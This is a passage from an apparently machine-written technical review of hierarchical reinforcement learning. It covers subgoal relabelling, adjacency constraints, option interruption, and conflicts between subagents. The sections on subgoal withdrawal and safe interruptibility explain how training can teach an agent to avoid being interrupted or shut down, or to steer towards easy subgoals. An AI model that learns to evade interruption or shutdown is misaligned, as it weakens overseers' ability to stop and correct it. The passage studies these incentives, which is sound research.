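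HAC agents with three levels outperformed those with two in every task, and both outperformed flat agents. The two-level version also beat HIRO at balancing a pendulum, moving a robot arm and walking a four-legged robot to a target. This doesn't show that assuming a perfect worker is the better way to handle the worker's changing behavior, because HAC also has a feature that HIRO lacks. It treats places the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals, which gives it successes to learn from when rewards are sparse.

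### Updating the order the manager actually gave

Liu and Jing (October 2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, identify a gap in both methods. HAC can't distinguish between two workers that reach the same place after collecting task rewards of 1 and 10. HIRO can, but once it has changed "east" to "north" in the record, the record no longer directly updates the manager's estimate for east, the order the manager gave and may give again.

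Their method, HTB, relies on the fact that the effect of a single action doesn't depend on the order in force at the time. A step east from a particular square leads to the same places with the same probabilities whether the worker was obeying, disobeying or exploring. HTB therefore learns values for single steps and adds a count t of the steps left before the manager's next decision:

Q(t, s, g, a) = E[r + V(t−1, s′, g)] if t is greater than 1

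Q(1, s, g, a) = E[r + γV(c, s′, g′)], where g′ is the manager's next subgoal

V(t, s, g) = Q(t, s, g, a), where a is the action the current worker would take

If the current worker responds to the order "go to the chest" by stepping east, the program can update the value of that order from any recorded step east from the same square. This works only if the buffer contains steps like those the current worker would take. Each estimate builds on another estimate, so errors can accumulate. HTB gives these one-step updates a weight of only 0.05. It learns mainly from sums of recorded rewards and relabels subgoals as HIRO does.

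After 10 million steps, HTB succeeded in 32.8 per cent of attempts on Ant Fall, compared with 9.6 per cent for Liu and Jing's own run of HIRO. On Ant Push the figures were 14 and 0 per cent, but with only five runs of each method, the data are compatible with no improvement. Nachum and colleagues reported much higher scores for HIRO, 66 and 92 per cent respectively. Their figures are for the best policy found during training, which may account for part of the gap, but HTB has still beaten only a weak version of HIRO. More convincingly, HTB's success rate on Ant Fall was 19.2 percentage points lower when the agent learned without the one-step updates.

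### Keeping subgoals near

These methods let the manager choose any subgoal and then correct what the manager learns. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, instead restrict the choice to subgoals that the worker could reach in the c steps before the manager sets the next subgoal. The worker then reaches its subgoals more often, so it has more successes to learn from, and the manager has fewer subgoals to compare.

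Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the restriction does not reduce the return. Suppose the manager gives a new order every ten steps and wants to send the worker to a place 30 steps away. It can instead name the tenth state on the shortest route. The first ten steps of a shortest route are themselves a shortest route to the place where they end, so a perfect worker takes the same actions under either order. The proof assumes a perfect worker and a deterministic environment where every state can be reached from every other. In a random environment the restriction can reduce the return, but *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a longer version of the work, proves a limit on the loss.

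In practice, the manager pays a penalty for distant subgoals:

penalty = η × max(d/c − 1, 0)

The distance d is the number of steps the quickest policy would need to reach the subgoal, and η sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 10, a subgoal 30 steps away gets a penalty of 2η, and one within ten steps gets none. Because d is unknown, the agent trains a network on its own past routes to estimate which places are within c steps of each other.

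In five runs per task, the method matched HIRO in a grid maze with frequent rewards and outperformed it on the other four tasks, including one where the agent had to fetch a key and use it to open a chest. Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting a fixed amount from the manager's reward for each distant subgoal, much as HAC does, but this worked less well than their own penalty. Their penalty comes from a differentiable network, so its gradient also gives the direction in which the manager should move the subgoal.

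### Can an unreachable subgoal be useful?

If near and distant subgoals can produce the same actions, as Zhang and colleagues' proof implies, a manager can also get the actions it needs from a subgoal that the worker will never reach. HIRO's worker receives more reward the closer it gets to a subgoal, so even a very distant one influences where it goes next. HIRO's manager learns only from the task reward collected while the worker pursues it, so the manager isn't penalized if the worker fails to reach the subgoal.

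Suppose a worker covers only 60 per cent of any distance the manager sets as its subgoal, and the task reward is 6 metres away. A 6-metre subgoal would move the agent only 3.6 metres, so the manager learns to set a 10-metre one. The agent then collects the task reward, but the worker gets a lower reward than it would have with the 6-metre subgoal, because it finishes 4 metres short instead of 2.4.

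The manager uses the 10-metre mark only to steer the worker, but the mark is still a goal for the worker in the sense that its reward rises as it gets closer and is highest on arrival. Training therefore makes the worker better at reaching the mark. Once it can cover the full distance, it will overshoot the task reward by 4 metres, and the manager will have to learn again. Steering with a subgoal the worker can't reach also depends on the form of the worker's reward. If the worker receives 1 for reaching the subgoal exactly and 0 otherwise, an unreachable subgoal yields 0 whatever the worker does, so the worker can't learn from it which way to move.

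A designer can remove the manager's incentive to set subgoals the worker cannot reach. In *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025), the manager gets a positive return only if the worker reaches the assigned subgoal, and the program records failures, so the manager learns the limits of the worker's reach.

### Making the manager share the worker's reward

A low task reward may mean that the manager chose a bad subgoal or that the worker failed to reach a good one. The task reward alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the manager more information by adding the worker's return to what it maximises:

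manager's objective = task return + λ × worker's subgoal return

CHER adds the worker's return, weighted by λ, to the task return that the manager maximizes. FuN does the reverse, giving the worker a share of the task reward. CHER's worker still learns only from its subgoal reward, but the manager now has a reason to set subgoals that the worker can reach. Suppose one subgoal leads to a task return of 10 and a worker's return of −8, and another leads to 9 and −2. The manager chooses the first if λ = 0, but if λ is above 1/6 it chooses the second, giving up some task reward so that the worker does better.

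CHER also passes gradients from the worker's value estimates to the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues avoided this in FuN because they feared that subgoals would lose their meaning. That danger is smaller in CHER because these gradients push the manager towards subgoals the worker can reach, which helps keep subgoals connected to what the worker does.

On Ant Gather, CHER's best return averaged 4.10, compared with 3.04 for the same kind of hierarchy without the added term. In a task where automated vehicles had to smooth the traffic on a single-lane highway, the figures were 4,546 and 3,852. CHER learned a football task with a two-legged robot in half as many steps as HIRO, and HAC could not solve the task. CHER made little difference when the robot only had to walk forward. In a blog post about a four-room task, Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2020) report that the standard agent couldn't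 reach the diagonally opposite room because it headed straight there and ran into the walls.

Kreidieh and colleagues also measured how much the worker's policy shifted during training. It shifted less under CHER, which gives the manager a steadier target. A moderate value of λ worked best, and larger values slowed or stopped learning. A manager that gives too much weight to the worker's return could, for instance, set subgoals that keep the worker where it is, which earns the worker a perfect score but makes no progress on the task.

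### What would remain after training?

The values become outdated because the agent is still learning. Levy and colleagues point out that a subgoal's results become stable once the levels below have converged, and a manager that keeps collecting experience can then correct its estimates. The same applies to the overshooting worker. The manager can learn to order 6 metres once the worker reliably covers the full distance.

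However, learning can stop before this point. In the opening example, the manager may settle on the subgoal that reliably earns 2 and stop setting the one it values at 1.8. The worker then has no chance to demonstrate how well it can reach that second subgoal, and improvement stops. More exploration by the manager would solve this, but more training without that exploration might not.

Other disagreements, like the one over Dietterich's two doors, don't depend on how much either level has learned. Even a perfect worker can't cover a 30-step distance in ten steps, and a manager that receives only the task reward still has no reason to avoid setting that subgoal. In CHER, the manager keeps giving up task reward for easier subgoals as long as λ is above zero, so the term that reduces conflict during training can lower the task reward afterwards.

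Srivastava and Jerath give their manager a bonus for reliable subgoals, which might lead it to prefer a hallway junction to a narrow doorway that the worker sometimes misses. To try to avoid such a lasting drawback, they set the bonus equal to the change in a predictability score from one decision to the next. If the score goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4, the bonuses are 2 and −1 (ignoring discounting), and their sum is the last score minus the first. Because the intermediate scores cancel out, Srivastava and Jerath argue, the bonus can speed up the manager's learning without changing which policy is best for the task.

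## Can the higher level take a subgoal back?

A hierarchical agent should drop a subgoal that no longer serves its overall goal. A worker trained only on its subgoal reward isn't rewarded for doing this, so the manager has to withdraw the subgoal, but many hierarchies don't allow that.

### Running every option to its end

In call-and-return execution, the manager chooses an option and can't choose again until the option's own stopping rule ends it. The manager therefore can't act on anything the agent learns while the option is running. Researchers call this the commitment problem.

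Suppose the manager has sent the worker to fetch the key, and after two steps the agent sees that the chest is already open. Under call-and-return execution, the agent still goes to the key first. Reaching the chest that way takes eight more steps, while going straight there takes two. If reaching the chest is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, going to the key first is worth 0.9⁸ × 10, or about 4.3, and going straight to the chest is worth 0.9² × 10, or 8.1.

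Some systems end an option early only when something goes wrong. Klissarov and colleagues describe JARVIS-1, a Minecraft agent in which a language model plans a series of options. An option ends when it reaches its goal, runs out of time or produces an error. After an error, the planner diagnoses it and makes a new plan. Replanning after errors wouldn't help with the open chest, because the worker is making good progress towards the key.

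Committing to a subgoal has advantages. Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy*, note that agents generally learn faster with longer options, but end up with worse results if the options don't suit the task. Some earlier researchers claimed that a hierarchy is only better than a flat agent if it finishes the subtasks it starts.

### The interruption theorem

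Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) propose checking at every step whether the current option is still worth continuing. The manager interrupts option o in state s if continuing is worth less than choosing again:

Q(s, o) < V(s)

In the chest example, 4.3 is less than 8.1, so the manager withdraws the subgoal of fetching the key. Both values measure task reward, so the worker's subgoal reward doesn't affect the decision.

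The interruption theorem states that this never lowers the expected task return from any state. The return is strictly higher from any state where the agent has some chance of running into an interruption. The theorem holds for any set of options, under three conditions:

- The manager's choices depend only on the current state.
- Q and V are the true values of the manager's existing policy, calculated as if every option ran to its end.
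- Nothing changes except that options can now stop early in states where Q(s, o) is less than V(s). The options' actions and the manager's probabilities of choosing each option stay the same.

The manager doesn't have to interrupt in every state where it could, so it can still benefit if it knows the values in only some states.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose first that the agent can interrupt only the next option. If it doesn't interrupt, it behaves exactly as before, and if it does, its expected return from that state is V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o). For example, suppose the agent finds the chest open in a quarter of its attempts, always two steps after setting out. Interrupting then gains 8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 at that point, which adds 0.25 × 0.9² × 3.8, or about 0.77, to the expected return at the start. The same argument applies to each later option, so allowing interruption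 throughout can't reduce the expected return either.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the gain with an agent that crosses an open area using seven options, each of which takes it straight to a landmark. The shortest route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, which shortens the journey to 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425.

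In their other example, the agent has to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at position 1, and the other can take it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at position 2. If both options run to their ends, the mass has to brake almost to a standstill at position 1, which the task doesn't require, and the journey takes over 200 steps. With interruption, it takes 121.

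At the extreme, the manager can choose the best option at every step. Options can still be useful in this case, because planning with long options may find good values much faster than planning with single actions.

### Tasks that never end

The original theorem uses discounted returns. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, extend it to tasks that continue forever, where the aim is to earn as much reward per step as possible. They measure an option's value by how much more reward the agent will collect than its long-run average:

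q(s, o) = E[(R(t+1) − r̄) + (R(t+2) − r̄) + …]

Here r̄ is the average reward per step under the manager's existing policy. As before, the manager interrupts an option when continuing is worth less than choosing again. Wan and colleagues prove that interrupting this way can't lower the average reward, and that it raises the average if the agent keeps returning to states where it interrupts. They assume that the average doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

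They tested interruption in the four-room grid, where an agent had to travel repeatedly from a start square to a goal using only options for walking to hallways. Without interruption, its best strategy was to go to the lower hallway and rely on the options' random moves nearby to reach the goal. With interruption, it could go through the left hallway, set off for the lower one and interrupt that option on the way, most often in the square just above the goal. Over 30 runs of 400,000 steps, the agent earned more reward per step with interruption than without it. The agent's options were fixed, but it was still learning its values during the test, so interruption can help even before the values are exact.

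### Why the guarantee doesn't cover learning

The theorem assumes true values, but an agent that is still learning has only estimates. If it underestimates a good option, it may interrupt that option and never discover the error. The theorem also compares the same options with and without interruption, so it doesn't cover options that are changing. Option-critic's stopping gradient applies a similar comparison to options that are still being learned, and without a deliberation cost, the gradient tends to shrink them to single steps.

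Bloch (2011) shows in *Reducing Commitment to Tasks with Off-Policy Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* how easily a hierarchy can learn wrong values. In his example, actions A, B and C give rewards of 1, 10 and 100. The manager can take B itself or call a subtask that chooses between A and C. The subtask is worth 100 if it chooses well, but it sometimes tries A to explore. If the manager learns from one of those attempts, it may value the subtask at 1 and choose B instead. With simple Q-learning, the manager wrongly ranked B above the subtask half the time. To prevent this, Bloch skips the manager's update whenever a subtask is exploring.

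Liu and Jing calculate how much an agent can lose when its manager explores but its stopping rule uses only the current value estimates. In a small problem with two options, the agent's total loss compared with always choosing correctly is at least (T − 2)/64 after T steps, so it grows in proportion to time. An agent that chooses again at every step loses at most about 64 ln T + 2, which falls below the first agent's minimum loss after about 44,000 steps. This result describes a worst case, and Liu and Jing also give a problem where the stopping rule does better because it prevents the agent from exploring an option that really is worse.

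#### Finishing in practice, stopping in the calculation

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove a result related to the interruption theorem. If the options are fixed and the manager always picks the best one, making the options more likely to stop never worsens the final solution. But they point out that an agent that makes more decisions also has more chances to make mistakes while learning.

The Q(β) algorithm therefore uses two stopping rules. The agent follows its options for a long time while collecting experience, but it calculates their values as if they stopped more often. One test used a grid with four options, each of which walks in one direction until it reaches the edge. Small cliffs along the edges carry a penalty, so an agent that always finishes its options can't follow the best route, which stays inside the grid. Q(β) was the only method tested that did better than the best policy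 available without early stopping. In a pinball game, values calculated with an intermediate stopping probability worked best overall, although stopping at every step gave slightly better results by the end. A simpler method that considered early stopping only after training did about as well in this game.

Bloch also tried gradually reducing the agent's commitment to finishing subtasks as exploration went on, and on the taxi task this improved performance both during and after training. A manager may therefore do better if it lets workers finish their subgoals at first and withdraws subgoals more freely once its estimates are reliable.

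### A fixed limit for language-model agents

*Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of options to language-model agents that write and test machine-learning programs. Two agents take turns working on the same files. Each session counts as an option and ends after five experiments, or earlier if the agent decides to stop. The other agent then takes over with the files but without the previous conversation.

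This differs from the interruption theorem in that the limit takes effect whether or not continuing would be better. Li and colleagues prove that the effect of the limit on expected performance is

performance with limit − performance without limit = expected sum of (V − Q) over all interruptions

V is the value of handing over to the other agent, and Q is the value of letting the current one continue, both calculated as if later sessions had no limit. An interruption that cuts off useful work contributes a negative amount, so the limit helps only if the gains outweigh these losses.

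They tested the system on 75 data-science competitions, with six hours for each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol together earned a medal in 78.2 per cent of them when Opus started, while the better of the two models working alone earned one in 72.4 per cent. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the limit from that of using two models. A test that paired GPT-5.6-sol with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gives more direct evidence.

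| Starting agent | Medals without a limit | Medals with a limit of five experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.0% | 66.7% |

On their own, GPT-5.6-sol earned medals in 68.0 per cent of the competitions and Kimi K3 in 54.2 per cent. Without a limit, the starting agent used more than 80 per cent of the time. When GPT-5.6-sol started, the limit cut its share to 51 per cent. The pair did worse with the limit, perhaps because the stronger agent had less time. When Kimi started, the pair did better with the limit, but Kimi still used 81 per cent of the time, so a large shift of time to GPT-5.6-sol can't explain the improvement. Each figure in the table comes from a single run of the 75 competitions. In the GPT-first group without a limit, Kimi actually started in seven competitions.

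Both agents have the same task throughout, so a handover doesn't withdraw a subgoal. A worker that is still learning might learn to avoid interruptions, but these models can't because the system doesn't train them.

### What does a worker learn when the manager withdraws its subgoal?

The answer depends on how the training program treats the rewards that would have followed. The example below is arithmetic, not an observed result.

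Suppose a worker has to reach a key, and reaching it is worth 1 on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, a route of n steps is worth 0.9ⁿ at the start if the worker is sure to finish it. There are two routes:

- The short route takes two steps and passes the chest. Half the time the manager sees that the chest is open and withdraws the subgoal after the first step.
- The safe route takes four steps and never passes the chest, so the manager never withdraws the subgoal.

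#### Withdrawal as an end with no reward

If the program treats withdrawal as the end of the attempt, the short route is worth 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 and the safe route is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so the worker learns to take the safe route. This is bad for the task because the agent no longer passes the chest and the manager doesn't learn that the key is unnecessary.

The worker chooses the safe route whenever the chance of withdrawal on the short route is above 19 per cent. A penalty like the −100 that Dietterich gave subtasks for stopping outside their goal states would make the worker avoid withdrawal even more strongly.

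The worker has an incentive to avoid withdrawal only if its actions affect how likely withdrawal is. If the manager withdrew the subgoal with 10 per cent probability at every step on either route, the short route would be worth 0.656 and the long one 0.430. The worker would take the short route, as it would without any withdrawals.

#### Learning as though the subgoal still stood

The program can instead estimate the reward the worker would have received by continuing and use this estimate for the rest of the worker's return. The short route is then worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the safe route is still worth 0.656, so the worker takes the short route no matter how often the manager withdraws the subgoal.

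When SOL updates an option, it includes the value of continuing that option from the next state, even if the manager then chooses a different one. Bloch's algorithm updates subtasks the same way.

These values are higher than the reward the worker actually receives, which averages only 0.405 on the short route. The overestimate doesn't distort the worker's choice between routes, but it could mislead a manager that uses the worker's value estimates to choose subgoals, as CHER's manager does.

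#### A return that runs on into the next subgoal

The program can also include rewards for later subgoals in the worker's return. FuN's worker learns from this kind of return, because its manager issues a new subgoal at every step. In the example, the value of the short route would then depend on which subgoal the manager sets after withdrawing the key. To keep the calculation simple, the example counts only the first subgoal the worker reaches.

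| What the program does after a withdrawal | Short route | Safe route | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the attempt with no reward | 0.405 | 0.656 | Safe |
| Continues as though the subgoal still stood | 0.81 | 0.656 | Short |
| Counts the next subgoal, one step away | 0.81 | 0.656 | Short |
| Counts the next subgoal, ten steps away | 0.562 | 0.656 | Safe |

The worker can now gain by causing a withdrawal. Suppose its subgoal is ten steps away and worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If stepping onto an adjacent square makes the manager replace that subgoal with one two steps from the square, the worker can earn a reward after three steps, worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. It therefore learns to step onto that square, whether or not the new subgoal is better for the task. In general, it gains by steering towards places where the manager sets easy subgoals.

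### Safe interruptibility

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a similar problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), where a human operator interrupts the agent. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or carry in boxes from outside, and the carrying is more important. When it rains, the operator shuts the robot down and takes it inside. If the robot loses reward each time, it may learn to stay indoors.

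"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible, roughly, if it still learns to behave as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it. The paper proves that Q-learning has this property, given enough exploration. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, lacks it but can be modified to have it. Sarsa updates its values using the next action the agent actually takes, even if the operator forces that action. Q-learning instead uses the action with the highest estimated value, so a forced action doesn't lower the value of the step before it.

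In a hierarchy, the manager takes the operator's place. A Q-learning worker can ignore withdrawals in the same way if the program keeps the old subgoal g in the update's estimate of later reward, max Q(s′, g, a′). But if the program records the withdrawal as the end of an attempt, it replaces this estimate with 0, and the worker learns to avoid withdrawal.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof also doesn't apply directly to a hierarchy. Their operator overrides the agent's actions without changing its reward function, while a manager that replaces a subgoal changes what the worker is rewarded for. The manager may also be learning, so the worker's behaviour can affect when the manager withdraws subgoals in future.

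Bloch's experiments come closest to testing this in a hierarchy. In a 100-by-2 grid, his manager chose again at every step between a subtask for reaching the goal and one for jumping off a cliff. The agents learned well without committing to finish subtasks, as long as they used his corrected updates, though a flat agent still did better. But Bloch measured total reward, not whether the subtasks learned to avoid or provoke withdrawal. Wan and colleagues couldn't have observed such an effect because their options were fixed. We therefore still don't know from these experiments whether workers in a trained hierarchy behave as the arithmetic predicts. A direct test would give a worker two routes with different chances of withdrawal and compare its choices under each training method.

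## Can subgoals conflict with one another?

When a manager sets several subgoals, its workers can interfere with one another even if each subgoal is a sensible means to the task. Reaching one subgoal can undo another if the agent pursues them in turn, and subgoals pursued at the same time may require different actions at once.

### Three blocks and two subgoals

The standard example of subgoals that undo each other is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in the 1970s. It comes from classical planning, where a program is given the effects of every action and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

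Block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The planner splits the goal into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", and finishes one before starting the other.

| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C ("B on C" reached) |
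| 2 | A onto B ("A on B" reached) | B to the table ("B on C" undone) |
| 3 | A to the table ("A on B" undone) | C to the table |
| 4 | B onto C ("B on C" reached) | A onto B ("A on B" reached) |
| 5 | A onto B (tower finished) | A to the table ("A on B" undone) |
| 6 | | B onto C ("B on C" reached) |
| 7 | | A onto B (tower finished) |

The planner has to undo whichever subgoal it achieves first to reach the other, so a planner that works on each subgoal only once ends with one unmet. If it keeps going back to whichever subgoal is unmet, it finishes in five or seven moves. The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B.

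Both subgoals hold in the finished tower, so they are compatible. The extra moves come from finishing one subgoal before starting the other, as call-and-return execution does. A manager that can interrupt its workers avoids these moves. Suppose each move gives a reward of −1 and the manager has started on "A on B". Once C is on the table, finishing the tower would take four more moves if the manager carried on, but only two if it switched to "B on C". It therefore interrupts, since a return of −2 is better than −4.

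The workers' own rewards wouldn't discourage the detour. If a worker earns 1 each time it puts A on B, it earns 2 on the five-move route and only 1 on the three-move route.

### A robot that never arrives

The blocks planner wastes moves but finishes the tower if it keeps going. Dietterich describes a hierarchy that never finishes, in a variant of his maze with two rooms and two doors. Unlike in the original maze, the robot can move west in this variant, so it can return to the left room.

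The subtask for the left room ends when the robot leaves that room. A similar definition seems natural for the right room, with the subtask ending when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Under this definition, the worker heads for the goal, the upper door or the lower door, whichever is nearest. A robot that has just entered the right room is next to a door, so it goes straight back to the left room, where its subtask is to leave again. According to Dietterich, the robot loops forever unless it starts in one of a few states near the goal.

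Each worker performs its subtask perfectly on every lap, but the agent as a whole loses 1 point of reward for every move. The manager can't break the loop because the hierarchy gives it only one suitable subtask in each room.

Dietterich solves this by changing one goal condition so that the right room's subtask succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal. Suppose the robot has come in by the lower door, where the goal is six moves away and one step west takes it back out. The table uses Dietterich's usual penalty of 100 for a subtask that stops outside its goal states.

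| What counts as success in the right room | Worker's return for leaving | Worker's return for going to the goal | Worker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal or leaving the room | −1 | −6 | Leave |
| Reaching the goal only | −1 − 100 = −101 | −6 | Go to the goal |

The left room's subtask stays as it was. Even with the faulty condition, the robot could have satisfied both subgoals at once, because a robot at the goal is also outside the left room. The loop arose because the condition let one worker succeed more easily by undoing the other's result. Dietterich warns that such mistakes can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

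### Q-decomposition

Subgoals can conflict when an agent pursues them one after another, because reaching one may leave the agent in a state that makes the next harder to reach. They can also conflict when the agent pursues them at the same time, if they require incompatible actions such as moving left and moving right.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build an agent from several subagents. Each has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values from it. A central arbitrator adds up these values and picks the action with the highest sum:

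Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The arbitrator has a simpler job than the managers described so far because it sets no subgoals. The task reward is the sum of the subagents' rewards, so each subagent pursues a part of the task.

Russell and Zimdars prefer this design to one in which subagents recommend actions, because the recommendations can omit the action with the highest total reward. Suppose a task ends when the agent goes left, right or up. Subagent L gets a reward of 1 for left, subagent R gets 1 for right, and each gets 0.6 for up. If each subagent could only recommend the action that earned it the most reward, L would recommend left and R would recommend right, and the arbitrator would never learn that going up is worth 1.2 in total.

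The agent can also wait, which earns no reward and leaves the state unchanged. Suppose the subagents use Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9. Subagent L then values waiting at 0.9 × 1, because Q-learning calculates the value as if L's best action, going left, will come next. The same calculation applies to subagent R, whose best action is going right.

| Action | Value to subagent L | Value to subagent R | Sum |
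|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The arbitrator chooses to wait. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it chooses to wait again, and the agent never collects any reward. Each subagent's value would be correct if that subagent controlled the next action, but the agent can't go left and right on the same step.

#### Learning from what the whole agent does

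The remedy is for each subagent to use Sarsa, so that it learns from the action the arbitrator actually picks next. The first subagent's update is

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α [r₁ + γQ₁(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a)]

Here r₁ is the subagent's own reward and a′ is the next action of the whole agent. Suppose the subagents in the example switch to Sarsa while the agent is still waiting, and α is 1. Waiting leads only to more waiting, so each update multiplies its value by 0.9. The summed value of waiting falls from 1.8 to 1.62, 1.46, 1.31 and then 1.18, which is less than the 1.2 for going up, so the arbitrator chooses up. From then on, waiting for one step is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the agent has no reason to go back to waiting.

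Russell and Zimdars show that if every subagent uses Sarsa, the whole agent reaches the best possible policy for the task, and that local Q-learning leads to worse behaviour. Q-learning's values ignore actions forced on the agent, so when subagents share a body, each one overestimates the reward it will get. The same property made Q-learning the better choice for safe interruptibility.

### How common is endless waiting?

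Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state an attractor if subagents with this false assumption would make the agent stay there whenever it can. In their similar example, which lacks the option of going up, an agent with two goals worth r₁ and r₂ waits when the discount factor γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). With equal rewards, it waits whenever γ is above 0.5. Adding the compromise of going up, worth 1.2 in total, raises this threshold only to 0.6.

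The agent in this example resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey of philosophy that starves because it can't choose between food and water, except that the agent gets stuck even without a tie. If one goal is worth 1 and the other 0.8, waiting still scores 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, so the agent waits. Laroche and colleagues point out that making the agent's choices partly random wouldn't help. The agent can also wander among several such states without ever completing a goal.

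In another of their examples, the agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, each two moves away in a different direction. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the subagents' values add up to

- 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36 for a step towards any fruit
- 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 for walking into the wall, which leaves the agent where it is

The agent therefore walks into the wall forever.

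Laroche and colleagues prove that a task can't produce attractors if, for every subagent, no action is worse than losing a turn. They give the example of scheduling, where each subagent is responsible for progress on one job, and work on other jobs at most delays that progress. Navigation tasks usually don't meet this condition because going towards one place can take the agent away from another.

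#### Pac-Boy

The problem was tested in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, and touching a ghost loses 10. Each possible fruit position had a subagent that observed only Pac-Boy's position and whether its own fruit was still there.

| What each subagent assumes about later actions | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
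| They will suit this subagent best | 0.9 | Pac-Boy goes to the centre and stays there until a ghost comes close |
| They will suit this subagent best | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| They will be random | 0.9 | Pac-Boy rarely eats all the fruit |
| They will be the ones the whole agent prefers | 0.9 | Near-optimal, but it struggles to finish the last fruits |

The low discount factor works because it makes waiting less attractive, but it also makes the subagents short-sighted. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, subagents that predicted the whole agent's choices did better than the short-sighted ones, even with noise of 100 times the variance. Subagents that assume random actions also avoid attractors, but they overestimate danger. For example, they would keep the agent off a bridge because an agent moving at random is likely to fall off.

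Laroche and colleagues prove that predicting the whole agent's choices leads to the best policy if every subagent sees the full state. But Pac-Boy has about 10²⁸ states, far too many for each subagent to track separately. Its subagents therefore saw only part of the state and could only guess what the arbitrator would do. Dietterich's subtasks involve much the same trade-off between finding the best policy and keeping the number of states manageable.

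### One manager with several workers

When each worker has its own body, one can go left while another goes right, though they can still collide. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) extends feudal reinforcement learning to this case. In its system, FMH, one manager sends a separate message to each of several workers. The manager learns from the task reward, and each message determines what the worker that receives it is rewarded for.

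They compared FMH with two systems in which all agents share the task reward. In DDPG, every agent learns separately. In MADDPG, the training program can also use the observations and actions of all the agents.

#### Finding the right landmark

In the first task, a "speaker" that can't move sees which landmark each "listener" should reach. The listeners can move but don't know their targets. FMH makes the speaker the manager. A listener's reward depends on how close it is to the landmark the speaker names, and the speaker's reward depends on how close the listeners are to their true targets. If the speaker names the wrong landmark, a listener is still rewarded for approaching it.

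The figures below are average rewards per listener after 100,000 training episodes, and values closer to zero are better. The last column is for an agent that simply goes to the middle of the landmarks.

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Going to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
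| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

MADDPG matched FMH on the smallest version of the task. With ten listeners, both shared-reward systems did worse than an agent that ignores the messages and goes to the middle. One likely reason is that a listener can't tell from a shared reward whether its own movement or someone else's changed the reward. An FMH worker's reward instead depends on its distance from its own landmark.

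FMH also had an advantage because its designers fixed in advance what each message meant for a worker's reward, while the agents in the other systems had to work out a shared code. FMH's workers trained for 10,000 episodes before the manager began to learn, though with 12 landmarks FMH beat the other systems even without this head start. Having the manager keep each message unchanged for several steps mattered more. When it could change its message at every step, FMH did only about as well as MADDPG.

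#### Avoiding collisions

The second task gives the workers more opportunity to obstruct one another. Three listeners must cover three target landmarks and ignore three decoys, and only the speaker can tell which are which. The listeners are large and receive a penalty when they collide.

Ahilan and Dayan penalised the workers, but not the manager, for collisions, so the workers' rewards didn't depend only on the manager's orders. If the manager sent two workers to the same landmark, each would be rewarded for approaching it and penalised for bumping into the other. The manager's only reason to avoid such orders would be that they left another target uncovered.

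After training, FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and agents in both other systems collided more than four times as often as FMH's. In a version where one worker was faster than the others, the manager always sent it to the farthest target when the other two targets were close. The manager had therefore learned to divide the work according to the workers' abilities.

Collisions are the closest measure of conflict in these experiments, but they can have causes other than conflicting subgoals. Agents that don't know where to go may collide because they crowd into the same area. A more direct test would keep the hierarchy the same and vary how often the best routes to the assigned landmarks cross.

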